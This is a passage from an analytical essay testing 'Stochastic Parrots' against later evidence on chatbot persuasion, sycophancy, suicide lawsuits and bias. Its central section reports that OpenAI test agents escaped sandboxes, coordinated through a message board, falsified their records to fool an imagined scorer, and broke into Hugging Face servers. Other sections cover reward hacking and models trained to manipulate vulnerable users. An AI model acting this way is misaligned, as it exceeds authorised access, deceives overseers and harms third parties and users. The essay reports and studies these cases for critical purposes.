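The same ability can undo some of the harm that McGuffie and Newhouse feared. In a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, participants explained why they believed a conspiracy theory, and a chatbot replied with evidence against those particular reasons. According to *Just the Facts* (2026), the reductions in belief had effect sizes of 0.79 and 1.15. These effect sizes are the change in belief divided by the typical spread in people's answers, and anything above 0.8 conventionally counts as large.

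The finding has held up in later work. *Just the Facts* reports that the effect persisted when the AI disclosed that it was trying to persuade, when it wrote half as much, and when a single tailored message replaced the dialogue. The effect shrank substantially only when the AI had to argue without facts. A 2025 study by Boissin and colleagues found that the dialogues worked even when participants thought the AI was human. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also co-wrote that study, so it isn't a fully independent replication.

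The success of shorter replies and single messages seems at odds with the political experiments, where conversation and many claims were important. One possible reason is that evidence flatly contradicts many conspiracy theories, so a few facts that answer a person's own reasons may be enough. A single fact rarely settles a question about taxes or immigration, so a persuader has to make many supporting points.

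*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that the same technique can also instil false beliefs. People who have had a false belief corrected may be no better protected against the next one, according to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025). The outcome therefore depends largely on what the person running the model wants it to argue.

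### From paid volunteers to real campaigns

The participants in all the experiments by Hackenburg and both groups of colleagues were paid online survey-takers who had agreed to discuss an assigned topic with a stranger. In 2026, a typical conversation on policy lasted 14 minutes. Some of the shift could come from participants giving the answers they thought researchers wanted, but this can't easily explain an effect that was still detectable many months later. The larger problem is that most people ignore political messages from strangers.

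Suppose a campaign contacts a million people and 1% of them take part in a conversation like those in the experiments. If their agreement rises by 13 points, the average across the million rises by 0.13 points. Ten months later, when 1.9 points of that rise remain, the average is up by about 0.02 points. The campaign would often gain more by finding more people willing to talk than by finding a more persuasive model. The Rybar posts similarly depended on accounts that already had followers.

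Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI for two-way exchanges with the public. The clearest example of harm in OpenAI's reports is a scam, probably based in Cambodia, that bought social media advertisements aimed at Indonesian men. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. Human operators, with help from ChatGPT, then pressed the men for larger and larger payments. OpenAI estimated that the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, although most of the evidence came from the scammers' own messages. The targets wanted to talk, so the scammers didn't have to persuade them to sit through a conversation.

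The same is true of the hundreds of millions of people who talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Nobody has to recruit this audience, so the companies that decide what their chatbots will argue for may be better placed to influence opinion than any fake crowd. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or keep fading, which Hackenburg and colleagues list as a question for future research. The answer matters more than the size of the effect on the first day.

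Average effects may also be the wrong measure for extremist recruitment. A political campaign needs thousands of votes, but a violent group can do great damage with one or two recruits and can look for them among people who are already curious. The experiments mostly concerned ordinary policy questions, and no ethical study could try to recruit participants into a terrorist group. Better evidence would have to come from real cases, such as the chat records of people convicted of extremist violence. Investigators could check whether those people had mainly read crowded forums or had spent hours talking to a chatbot that agreed with them.

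## Chatbots that people treat as persons

A chatbot that agrees with its user for hours can do harm even if nobody set out to persuade or recruit anyone. According to Bender and colleagues' account, people would listen to it because readers automatically imagine a mind behind fluent text.

In its conclusion, "Stochastic Parrots" warns of "extreme harms" from applications that mimic humans. It also calls work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development", because developers need to understand its effects in advance.

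"Stochastic Parrots" doesn't specify what the extreme harms would be. Its conclusion names stereotyping, denigration, extremism and wrongful arrest, none of which involves a user who grows attached to a machine. It also describes readers who take a model's output for the words of an accountable person or organisation. Most chatbot users know they are talking to a machine, but some come to believe the machine itself is a person. This mistake is slightly different but comes from the same human habit.

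### The engineer who believed LaMDA

In June 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, thought the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine had been testing whether it produced hateful or discriminatory language. He published an edited transcript in which LaMDA's replies described a fear of being switched off and compared being switched off to death. Google said its reviewers had found no good evidence for his claim. It put him on leave and, in July, dismissed him.

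Gebru and Mitchell responded in the same newspaper with *We warned Google that people might believe AI was sentient. Now it's happening* (2022). The headline was fair, since Lemoine worked on this technology and his knowledge of it didn't protect him from the illusion. But he was one man, and he was the main person to suffer, because he lost his job. The episode confirms that people attribute minds to chatbots, but it provides little evidence about extreme harms.

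The transcript is poor evidence about LaMDA's inner life. Lemoine told the system he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient and asked whether that was true, and it agreed. A system that tends to agree with whatever the user implies would have given the same answer.

LaMDA also differed from the models that the 2021 paper surveyed. *LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) explains that Google paid people to rate whether its replies were sensible, specific and interesting. When someone chatted with LaMDA, the system drafted several replies, threw out those it scored as unsafe and sent the remaining one with the best predicted ratings. So Google had already tuned LaMDA's replies to suit readers in general, though not Lemoine in particular.

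### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update. The updated model praised bad ideas and, by OpenAI's description, also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or flatters its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest.

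To see how a company can produce this by accident, it helps to know how post-training works. (Post-training is whatever training follows text prediction.) In a common version, people compare pairs of replies and pick the one they prefer. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a score r that predicts those choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

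If reply A scores one point more than reply B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Finally, the developers adjust the chatbot to produce higher-scoring replies.

This procedure doesn't take into account why people preferred a reply. If they choose the agreeable answer over the accurate one slightly more often than not, agreeable answers get higher scores and the chatbot learns to agree. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found in real comparison data that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's stated views.

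OpenAI explained the April update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked useful on its own, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did.

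Users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update anyway. Outsiders can't check this account, which is OpenAI's own, but it is unusually direct evidence about cause, because the company had little to gain by admitting that it had trained the model on users' approval and then relied on their approval to test it.

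### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had been using GPT-4o, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the April update came out, so the update can't have played a part. The law firm Edelson points out on its website that OpenAI reversed the update less than three weeks after his death.

In August 2025 his parents, whom Edelson represents, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* lists seven legal claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

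Adam allegedly started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about suicidal thoughts. According to the Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, his parents say that it validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts". They also say that it gave him information about methods, discouraged him from telling them how he felt and presented itself as understanding him better than his family did. Fortune (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family also alleges in the lawsuit that OpenAI blocks users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

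OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It blames Adam's "misuse" of the product and says he broke terms of service that forbid users to seek advice on self-harm, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. It says that he told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts had begun at 11, years before he used it, and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. It also says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. The full chat logs are under seal, so nobody outside the case can judge which side has selected from them more fairly.

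Both sides accept that the teenager talked to ChatGPT about suicide, but they disagree about what caused his death and who is responsible. OpenAI also relies on a clause in its terms of service in which users agree not to treat the output as their only source of truth. Bender and colleagues had linked the risks of synthetic text to the fact that no one is accountable for it. The court will have to decide how much of that responsibility a company can pass to a teenager through such a clause.

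No court has found that ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death. *Raine* is one of the cases named in the court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, the order brings lawsuits from several California counties before one San Francisco court, which will handle the shared questions about whether GPT-4o is a defective product. Most recently, in August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

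Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that four more private suits, filed on 14 October 2026, will probably join the same proceeding. On the same day, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately, citing some models' sycophancy and mimicry of human emotion as evidence that the company tries to manipulate users and make them dependent. These are also allegations, and they resemble the ones that states had just settled with Meta over social media.

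Belief in a chatbot's mind is most explicit in the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT told him his "love" had brought it to life and given it a soul, and convinced him his mother was trying to kill him. On 13 April 2026, a judge ruled that the estate's lawsuit could continue alongside a separate one brought for his mother's estate, without deciding whether the allegations were true (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

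If courts accept even part of these accounts, "extreme harms" was a fair description. But court cases can't show how common such harm is, because lawyers and reporters pick the worst events.

### Counting people in crisis

OpenAI published its own estimate in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The table below shows the shares it reported. The numbers of people are those shares multiplied by the 800 million weekly users that Altman had announced earlier that month.

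| What the conversation indicated | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

To get these figures, OpenAI worked with mental health clinicians to define each category, then estimated how often real conversations matched the definitions. The groups may overlap. OpenAI called the analysis initial and warned that small changes in method could alter the results a lot because such conversations are rare.

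Hypothetically, if the detection wrongly flagged 0.05% of ordinary users as suicidal, those errors would account for about 400,000 people, a third of the 1.2 million. The detection could also miss people who never put their intentions into words. Nobody has diagnosed any of the flagged users, and no outside researcher has repeated the count.

The table doesn't show that ChatGPT made anybody ill, either. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 5% of adults report having seriously thought about suicide in the past year, so any product with 800 million users will have many suicidal people among them. But the estimate does show the scale of the exposure. If a model responds badly to even one in a hundred of the people in the second row, that is 12,000 people a week.

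### Loneliness, dependence and being told you are right

Experiments are better evidence of cause. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

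People who spoke with the chatbot seemed less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence, while impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence among heavy users. This is the opposite of what we would expect if dependence were a kind of romance. Perhaps people also come to depend on a chatbot because it is useful, in which case dependence will grow as models become more competent.

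Most newspapers reported the trial's finding that people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign how much people used it, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. Because every participant had a chatbot, the trial can compare kinds of chatbot use but can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

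The evidence on sycophancy is stronger, because Cheng, Lee and colleagues did assign it at random. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), they first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with these writers 51% of the time.

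They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a sycophantic model or one that could disagree with them. Those who got the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

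These effects came from a single conversation, and the researchers measured people's intentions, not their actions. No one knows how long the effects last. But the participants' ratings fit OpenAI's experience in April 2025. People liked the replies that made their judgement worse, so a company that trains a model on their ratings will get more such replies.

### A model of the reader

Bender and colleagues argued that a language model's text does not rest on "any model of the reader's state of mind", because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine has no ability to do that. In a footnote, they considered systems that steer a model towards a certain style or topic. They argued that steering isn't the same as communicative intent, and that one way to tell the difference is to ask whether the system or its operator is accountable for the truth of the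 output.

That footnote is about intent, but a system that intends nothing might still carry information about its reader that changes what it writes. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) tested this by opening each prompt with a short biography of an invented user and then asking for an opinion. Larger models tended to give the answer that user would favour. On questions about philosophy and language research, the largest did so more than 90% of the time. Inferring who is taking part in a conversation helps a model predict how it continues, and models trained only to predict text also favoured the user's view.

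Training on approval can make a model use such inferences selectively. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Manipulation of so few users would barely change an average quality score. No one has shown that a commercial chatbot learned to do this with real users, but the experiment shows that the ordinary training method is enough to produce the behaviour.

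ChatGPT's memory can save notes about a user or draw on past chats, and the system gives the model this material along with the new message. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and tested models with and without those conversations. A stored profile of the user tended to increase agreement the most, by 45% in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models also echoed a user's political or personal outlook more, but only when they could infer it correctly from the conversations.

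If "a model of the reader's state of mind" means information that tracks what a reader believes and shapes the reply, current systems have one, and the 2021 sentence is false of them. A defender can say that "Stochastic Parrots" meant something richer, like the awareness one person has of another. None of these experiments shows that current systems have such awareness, but a system needs only the thinner kind of model to flatter a reader.

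A defender of the paper would say that the mistake didn't matter, because the paper was warning about the illusion of a mind. The best evidence for this comes from the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that used simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. ELIZA had almost no model of her. On this evidence, the prediction that people would attribute minds to chatbots easily passes the dependence test, since it holds however little information the program has about its user. Lemoine's case also fits this prediction well.

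The view that readers supply all the meaning explains the sycophancy results much less well. Cheng and colleagues found that telling people they were right changed their judgement, and that the effects persisted after accounting for how human the replies sounded and whether participants thought a person or an AI had written them. The view can explain why a user takes a reply seriously, but not why the reply so reliably suits that user. Denying that the model contributes any meaning obscured how that part of the harm arises. It would have led a careful reader of the 2021 paper to expect a chatbot to treat every user the same way, and to worry too little about what a company could do by training on each user's reactions.

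The recommendation in *Stochastic Parrots* was better than the explanation. A developer who had treated human mimicry as a bright line in 2021, and had worked out its effects before releasing anything, would have had a good chance of noticing both problems. A developer who took only the explanation from the paper might have settled for telling users that they were talking to a machine. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires such reminders for children at least every three hours. A reminder may weaken the illusion of a person, but it doesn't change the reward that taught the model to agree, which OpenAI can change and the user can't. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. It had tried to remove the model in August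 2025, but brought it back within days because so many users said they missed it.

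## Agents that act outside their instructions

A flattering chatbot does harm only if its user listens to it, but an agent can do harm directly because the tools it is connected to carry out its output as commands. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes no comparable harm.

Bender and colleagues defined a language model as a system that takes in text and returns "scores or string predictions". The harms they expected from its output fit that definition, because in every case a person reads the text, or an organisation uses the score, before anyone gets hurt. They also warned about energy use and misdirected research, which don't fit this pattern, but neither involves a model doing something nobody asked for.

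The definition doesn't rule out agents, because the commands they issue are also strings. Bender and colleagues wrote that newer models differ from older ones in the "spheres of influence they can possibly affect", but the new uses they had in mind were tasks such as summarising documents and answering questions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The two detailed accounts are OpenAI's technical report, published in August, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them six days on its premises.

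The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", data that proves an attack has worked. They were instructed to use only that weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, closed-off computing environments meant to keep them away from the internet and each other. It had also switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure the models' full capabilities.

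ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the specified weakness can't be used to attack the software. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks found a way to leave messages on an internal OpenAI service for downloading software, and asked other agents for ideas. More than 50 agents were writing to each other within hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks they discussed came from the 198 that no model had solved. One agent with a large computing budget became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, which other agents often divided up and passed on.

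On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that account owners had left exposed online. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues looked at the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that over 90% of them joined in.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says they took less than 13 hours to get from a single process to administrator access on several groups of machines. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

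The attack was already dying down when Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Many of them, including all the main coordinators, had stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that they were probably its own, and said so publicly the next day.

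### A scorer that wasn't reading

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents could have got full marks by submitting these flags. That would have been cheating, but it would not have required attacking anyone.

The agents didn't submit the flag because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive a scorer that didn't exist. Some learned to falsify entries in their own records. Wijk and colleagues examined roughly 1,300 records and found falsified entries in at least 96, all of them small trials.

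The agents targeted Hugging Face to look for information about how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It identified interest in the scorer as a reason for 97 agents, interest in solutions or records of other attempts at the tasks for 89, and helping the other agents for 21. When it had to pick one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30.

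OpenAI describes the motive differently, saying that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". If agents are only trying to get answers, hiding the answers may be enough to prevent a repeat, but if they are trying to defeat the examiner, a stricter examiner may give them more reason to interfere with it. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because most agents gave both reasons, and Wijk and colleagues admit that the two are often hard to tell apart.

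There was also disagreement about whether the agents recognised that they were breaking the rules. The records contradict the idea that they saw nothing wrong, since one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In July, before either report came out, Fortune (2026) had suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira may well be right, since nothing in the later reports suggests that the agents aimed to do damage.

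Such remarks seldom changed what happened next. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher to ask for access to private data because it considered this social engineering, although the agents were already working from a machine they had hacked. None tried to alert a human, and a search of all the records found only three to six agents that had considered it.

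The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, but the findings about motives are weaker. Wijk and colleagues had too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. They caught it missing data and describing a deceptive act too charitably, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them on purpose. They also couldn't run new tests on the research model behind the other 95%, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI chose which dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the cuts they didn't flag didn't matter to their conclusions.

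### What the training had rewarded

OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. When its staff reviewed the training records, they found that the model had also learned to cheat.

In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time. The page had no setting for this, so the agent took full control of the machine and changed the time. OpenAI says the model received a reward in cases like these too, and that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced it.

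Researchers call this reward hacking. GPT-4o's flattery had a similar origin, since in both cases the developers rewarded a result that looked good without checking how the model had achieved it. Broken links and missing files accidentally made some of OpenAI's training tasks impossible to do in the intended way, which gave a persistent model reason to try another.

The message board had precedents. In May, an agent in training needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. Others found the note and left their own. Later that month, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using internet access that they weren't supposed to have. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' traffic brought down the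 service they were using. OpenAI patched the service, erased the messages and restarted its tests on 7 July, and the new message board appeared the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know about the first message board or see why it mattered.

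OpenAI also calls the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, long working times and messages between agents. In its preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses for customers cut the models' tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Even if this reduction holds outside the company's own tests, wider use of agents could cancel it, as with false answers.

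Other agents have behaved similarly. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI research model found material the earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access to the same service. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, and cite an incident report by Britain's AI Security Institute on agents that exceeded their instructions during its cyber tests. The institute later reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks nobody had asked for. So the combination may be less rare than OpenAI suggests, although nobody has published a rate for ordinary use.

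### Why the 2021 paper has no agents in it

Perhaps the critics' view of language models kept them from considering this harm. Bender and colleagues argued that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it. A reader who took this to mean that a model can't pursue goals would have had no reason to ask what goals it might pursue.

But communicative intent is only the intention to convey something. A chess program works towards checkmate without trying to tell its opponent anything, and training can push a language model towards a high score in the same way. Even Bender and Koller's octopus, which understands no English, breaks into a communications system. They used the story to make a point about meaning and drew no warning from it, and an octopus has purposes of its own, which GPT-3 did not. Still, they could clearly imagine something acting effectively without understanding language.

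A simpler explanation is that agents lay outside the scope of a paper written in 2020. The models it surveyed produced text or scores, and their developers had not trained them with rewards for finishing long tasks. Reward hacking was already known, but OpenAI's work on it a decade ago, which the company cites, concerned other kinds of AI system. McGuffie and Newhouse also wrote in 2020 and thought much more highly of GPT-3, but they did not predict agents either. The dangers they described came from text that people would read.

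One comparison can't prove much, and the paper's scope doesn't fully excuse its omission of agents. "Stochastic Parrots" is about where the technology was heading, and it told researchers to work through possible uses before building anything. It foresaw crowds of fake extremists before anyone had deployed them. If the critics had expected models to become reliable at long tasks, they might have asked what would happen when someone connected one to a computer and left it running for days. Their belief that models succeed only at manipulating linguistic form gave them little reason to ask. That belief probably contributed to the omission, but on this evidence the paper would have left agents out even without it.

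A defender could reply that *Stochastic Parrots* already covers agents with its point that nobody is accountable for synthetic text. For five days, no person or company acknowledged being behind the intrusion at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, and after OpenAI came forward it was still unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", but The Record expected the incident to raise questions about liability.

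The accountability point also applies inside the message board, though nobody seems to have anticipated this. The agents read synthetic text from strangers and acted on it, and many took on assignments from the coordinator, which had no authority to give them. One agent eventually wrote that the board was "unauthenticated" and that "names can be posted by anyone". After another agent accidentally impersonated one of its peers, some began signing messages cryptographically, but a signature proved only which agent had written a message, and no person was accountable for any of them. The 2021 account of misplaced trust in fluent text describes this rather well, although here the readers were machines.

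The argument about accountability is too general to predict harms, though, because it covers who should answer for an action but not which actions to expect. An engineer who fully accepted it in June 2026 would still not have known to remove the impossible tasks or to look for agents leaving notes. Accountability does give companies an incentive to prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for a break-in will take more care to avoid one. OpenAI's staff might have stopped the run on 27 June if letting it continue had carried a known penalty. The argument also supports METR's later demand, reported by The Decoder, for independent investigators to trace such behaviour to its causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced it. In this case OpenAI decided whether outsiders could investigate.

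### Whether the agents needed to understand anything

A server runs a valid command whether or not the sender understands it, and the sender can read the result and try again.

This cycle of trying and checking also puts the Hugging Face agents outside Bender and Koller's argument, which covers only models that learn from text alone. The agents' training had included running commands on real machines and earning rewards for the outcome. The belief that models don't understand is no reason to rule out this kind of harm. If a defender of the parrot view accepts that such agents have some grasp of files and servers, then they are not parrots in the area where they did the damage. If the defender insists that they grasp nothing, they still took control of another company's machines.

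The agents wrote that the attack was out of scope, but this is weak evidence that they understood. One agent noted that the attack was outside its scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Human writing contains many examples of people who say they shouldn't do something and then do it, and a model could reproduce that pattern. Even if the agent did understand, that made little difference to what happened to Hugging Face.

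Wijk and colleagues write that agents were excited, felt pressure and sacrificed themselves for their peers. Bender has long objected to describing software in such terms, and her objection deserves more attention here than it usually gets, because the terms can mislead readers about why the agents acted as they did. "Altruism" suggests a kind character, whereas OpenAI thinks the cooperation came from training in which working with other agents brought higher rewards. Some mental words are hard to give up, however. It is difficult to explain why the agents kept falsifying their records without saying they believed a scorer would read them. We can read "believed" as shorthand for information that appears in the logs and shapes what the agent does, and leave open whether the agents have beliefs in any fuller sense.

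Researchers could test whether that belief caused the attack. They would give the same impossible tasks to two groups of agents in a properly sealed environment and tell one group, truthfully, that nothing will check how they got the flag. If the agents in that group calculate the flag, submit it and stop, while the others try to defeat the scorer, then the mistaken belief caused the attack.

If so, neither side of the argument about competence can fully explain the incident. The agents were skilled enough to get past a company's defences, but they were badly wrong about their own situation, and not only about the scorer. The coordinator treated Hugging Face's machines as a possible host for the test's target software, though Wijk and colleagues couldn't find any good reason to think so. A less capable system with the same false beliefs would have failed to get out of its sandbox. If these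 agents had been right about their situation, they might have cheated quietly on 8 July. Confident error, which critics had warned about, is part of the explanation, but it did serious harm only because the agents were so capable of acting on it.

### A Parrots author on autonomous agents

Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's authors, had addressed agents well before the break-in. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), she and three colleagues at Hugging Face argued that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. They placed systems on a scale. At the bottom, a model's output has no effect on what a program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which tools to use and how many steps to take, and at the top it writes and runs its own code without human limits. They granted that agents can be useful, but concluded that no one should build the kind at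 the top, mainly because of the safety risks.

This argument doesn't require models to understand language or to be incompetent, so Mitchell could make it without taking back anything she had signed in 2021. The evidence from July 2026 partly supports her. OpenAI found that the longer it allowed a model to work on a task, the more likely the model was to join the message board, as we would expect if risk grows with independence.

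The incident also shows a problem with the scale, which ranks systems by how much control people give them. OpenAI thought it was running confined agents on a narrow task, but the agents gained freedom of action on their own. A rule against building fully autonomous agents might not have covered this kind of test, but a rule about what agents can access and how long they can run would have. Human oversight can also fail, since people looked at the activity in June and let it continue.

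Other critics have adjusted less, or in other ways. Salvaggio set the parrot image aside for agents but continued to defend the paper. In *Media*, Bender lists two op-eds from the first half of 2026, one on the words people use for AI and one on why ChatGPT seems intelligent when it isn't. Both came out before the break-in, so they don't show how she viewed it. She can take agents seriously without changing her position, because it separates competence from intelligence. The events of July 2026 are harder to reconcile with her remark that forecasts of catastrophe are fiction about all-powerful machines. The agents at Hugging Face were far from all-powerful. In the days that Wijk and colleagues studied, they never found a general way to fool the scorer, but they got into another company's servers while trying.

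## Bias, leaked training data and energy use

A model needs much less skill to repeat a stereotype, leak a page it has memorised or use electricity than the highly skilled agents needed to break into Hugging Face. The predictions of these harms mostly hold whether or not one thinks models understand language. But developers later began to train models on people's ratings of their answers, and hundreds of millions of people started using the models. Both changes affected how the predictions turned out.

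### How web text becomes bias

The argument about bias starts with who writes on the web. Bender and colleagues cited surveys in which only 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia's contributors were women or girls. On Twitter, some people who received death threats had their own accounts suspended while the senders kept theirs. Older people who blogged against ageism had fewer incoming links than other bloggers, so software that collects web pages was less likely to find them. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a filter to keep pages similar to those Reddit users had linked to, which favoured much the same writers.

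A model trained to predict this text learns its patterns, including the biased ones. If writers mention a doctor's sex mainly when she is a woman, the model's output will do the same. One early study found that BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words.

Developers now do a great deal to change a model's answers after it has learned from the web, but this argument depends on the assumption that little happens between the training text and the answer.

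Some data filtering and post-training adds bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that African American English makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major data sets, partly because filters remove it disproportionately. Reward models, which score replies during post-training, were on average 4% less accurate on text in this dialect and often preferred standard English. The 2021 Stochastic Parrots argument covers the filters but nothing equivalent to the reward models.

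### Prejudice against a dialect

The best-known test of hidden bias also concerns African American English. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave tweets to 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, in prompts that never mentioned race. They measured the probability each model assigned to different words as descriptions of the writer. Some tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, one in the dialect ("I be so happy") and one in standard American English ("I am so happy").

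When researchers asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For people who wrote in African American English, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

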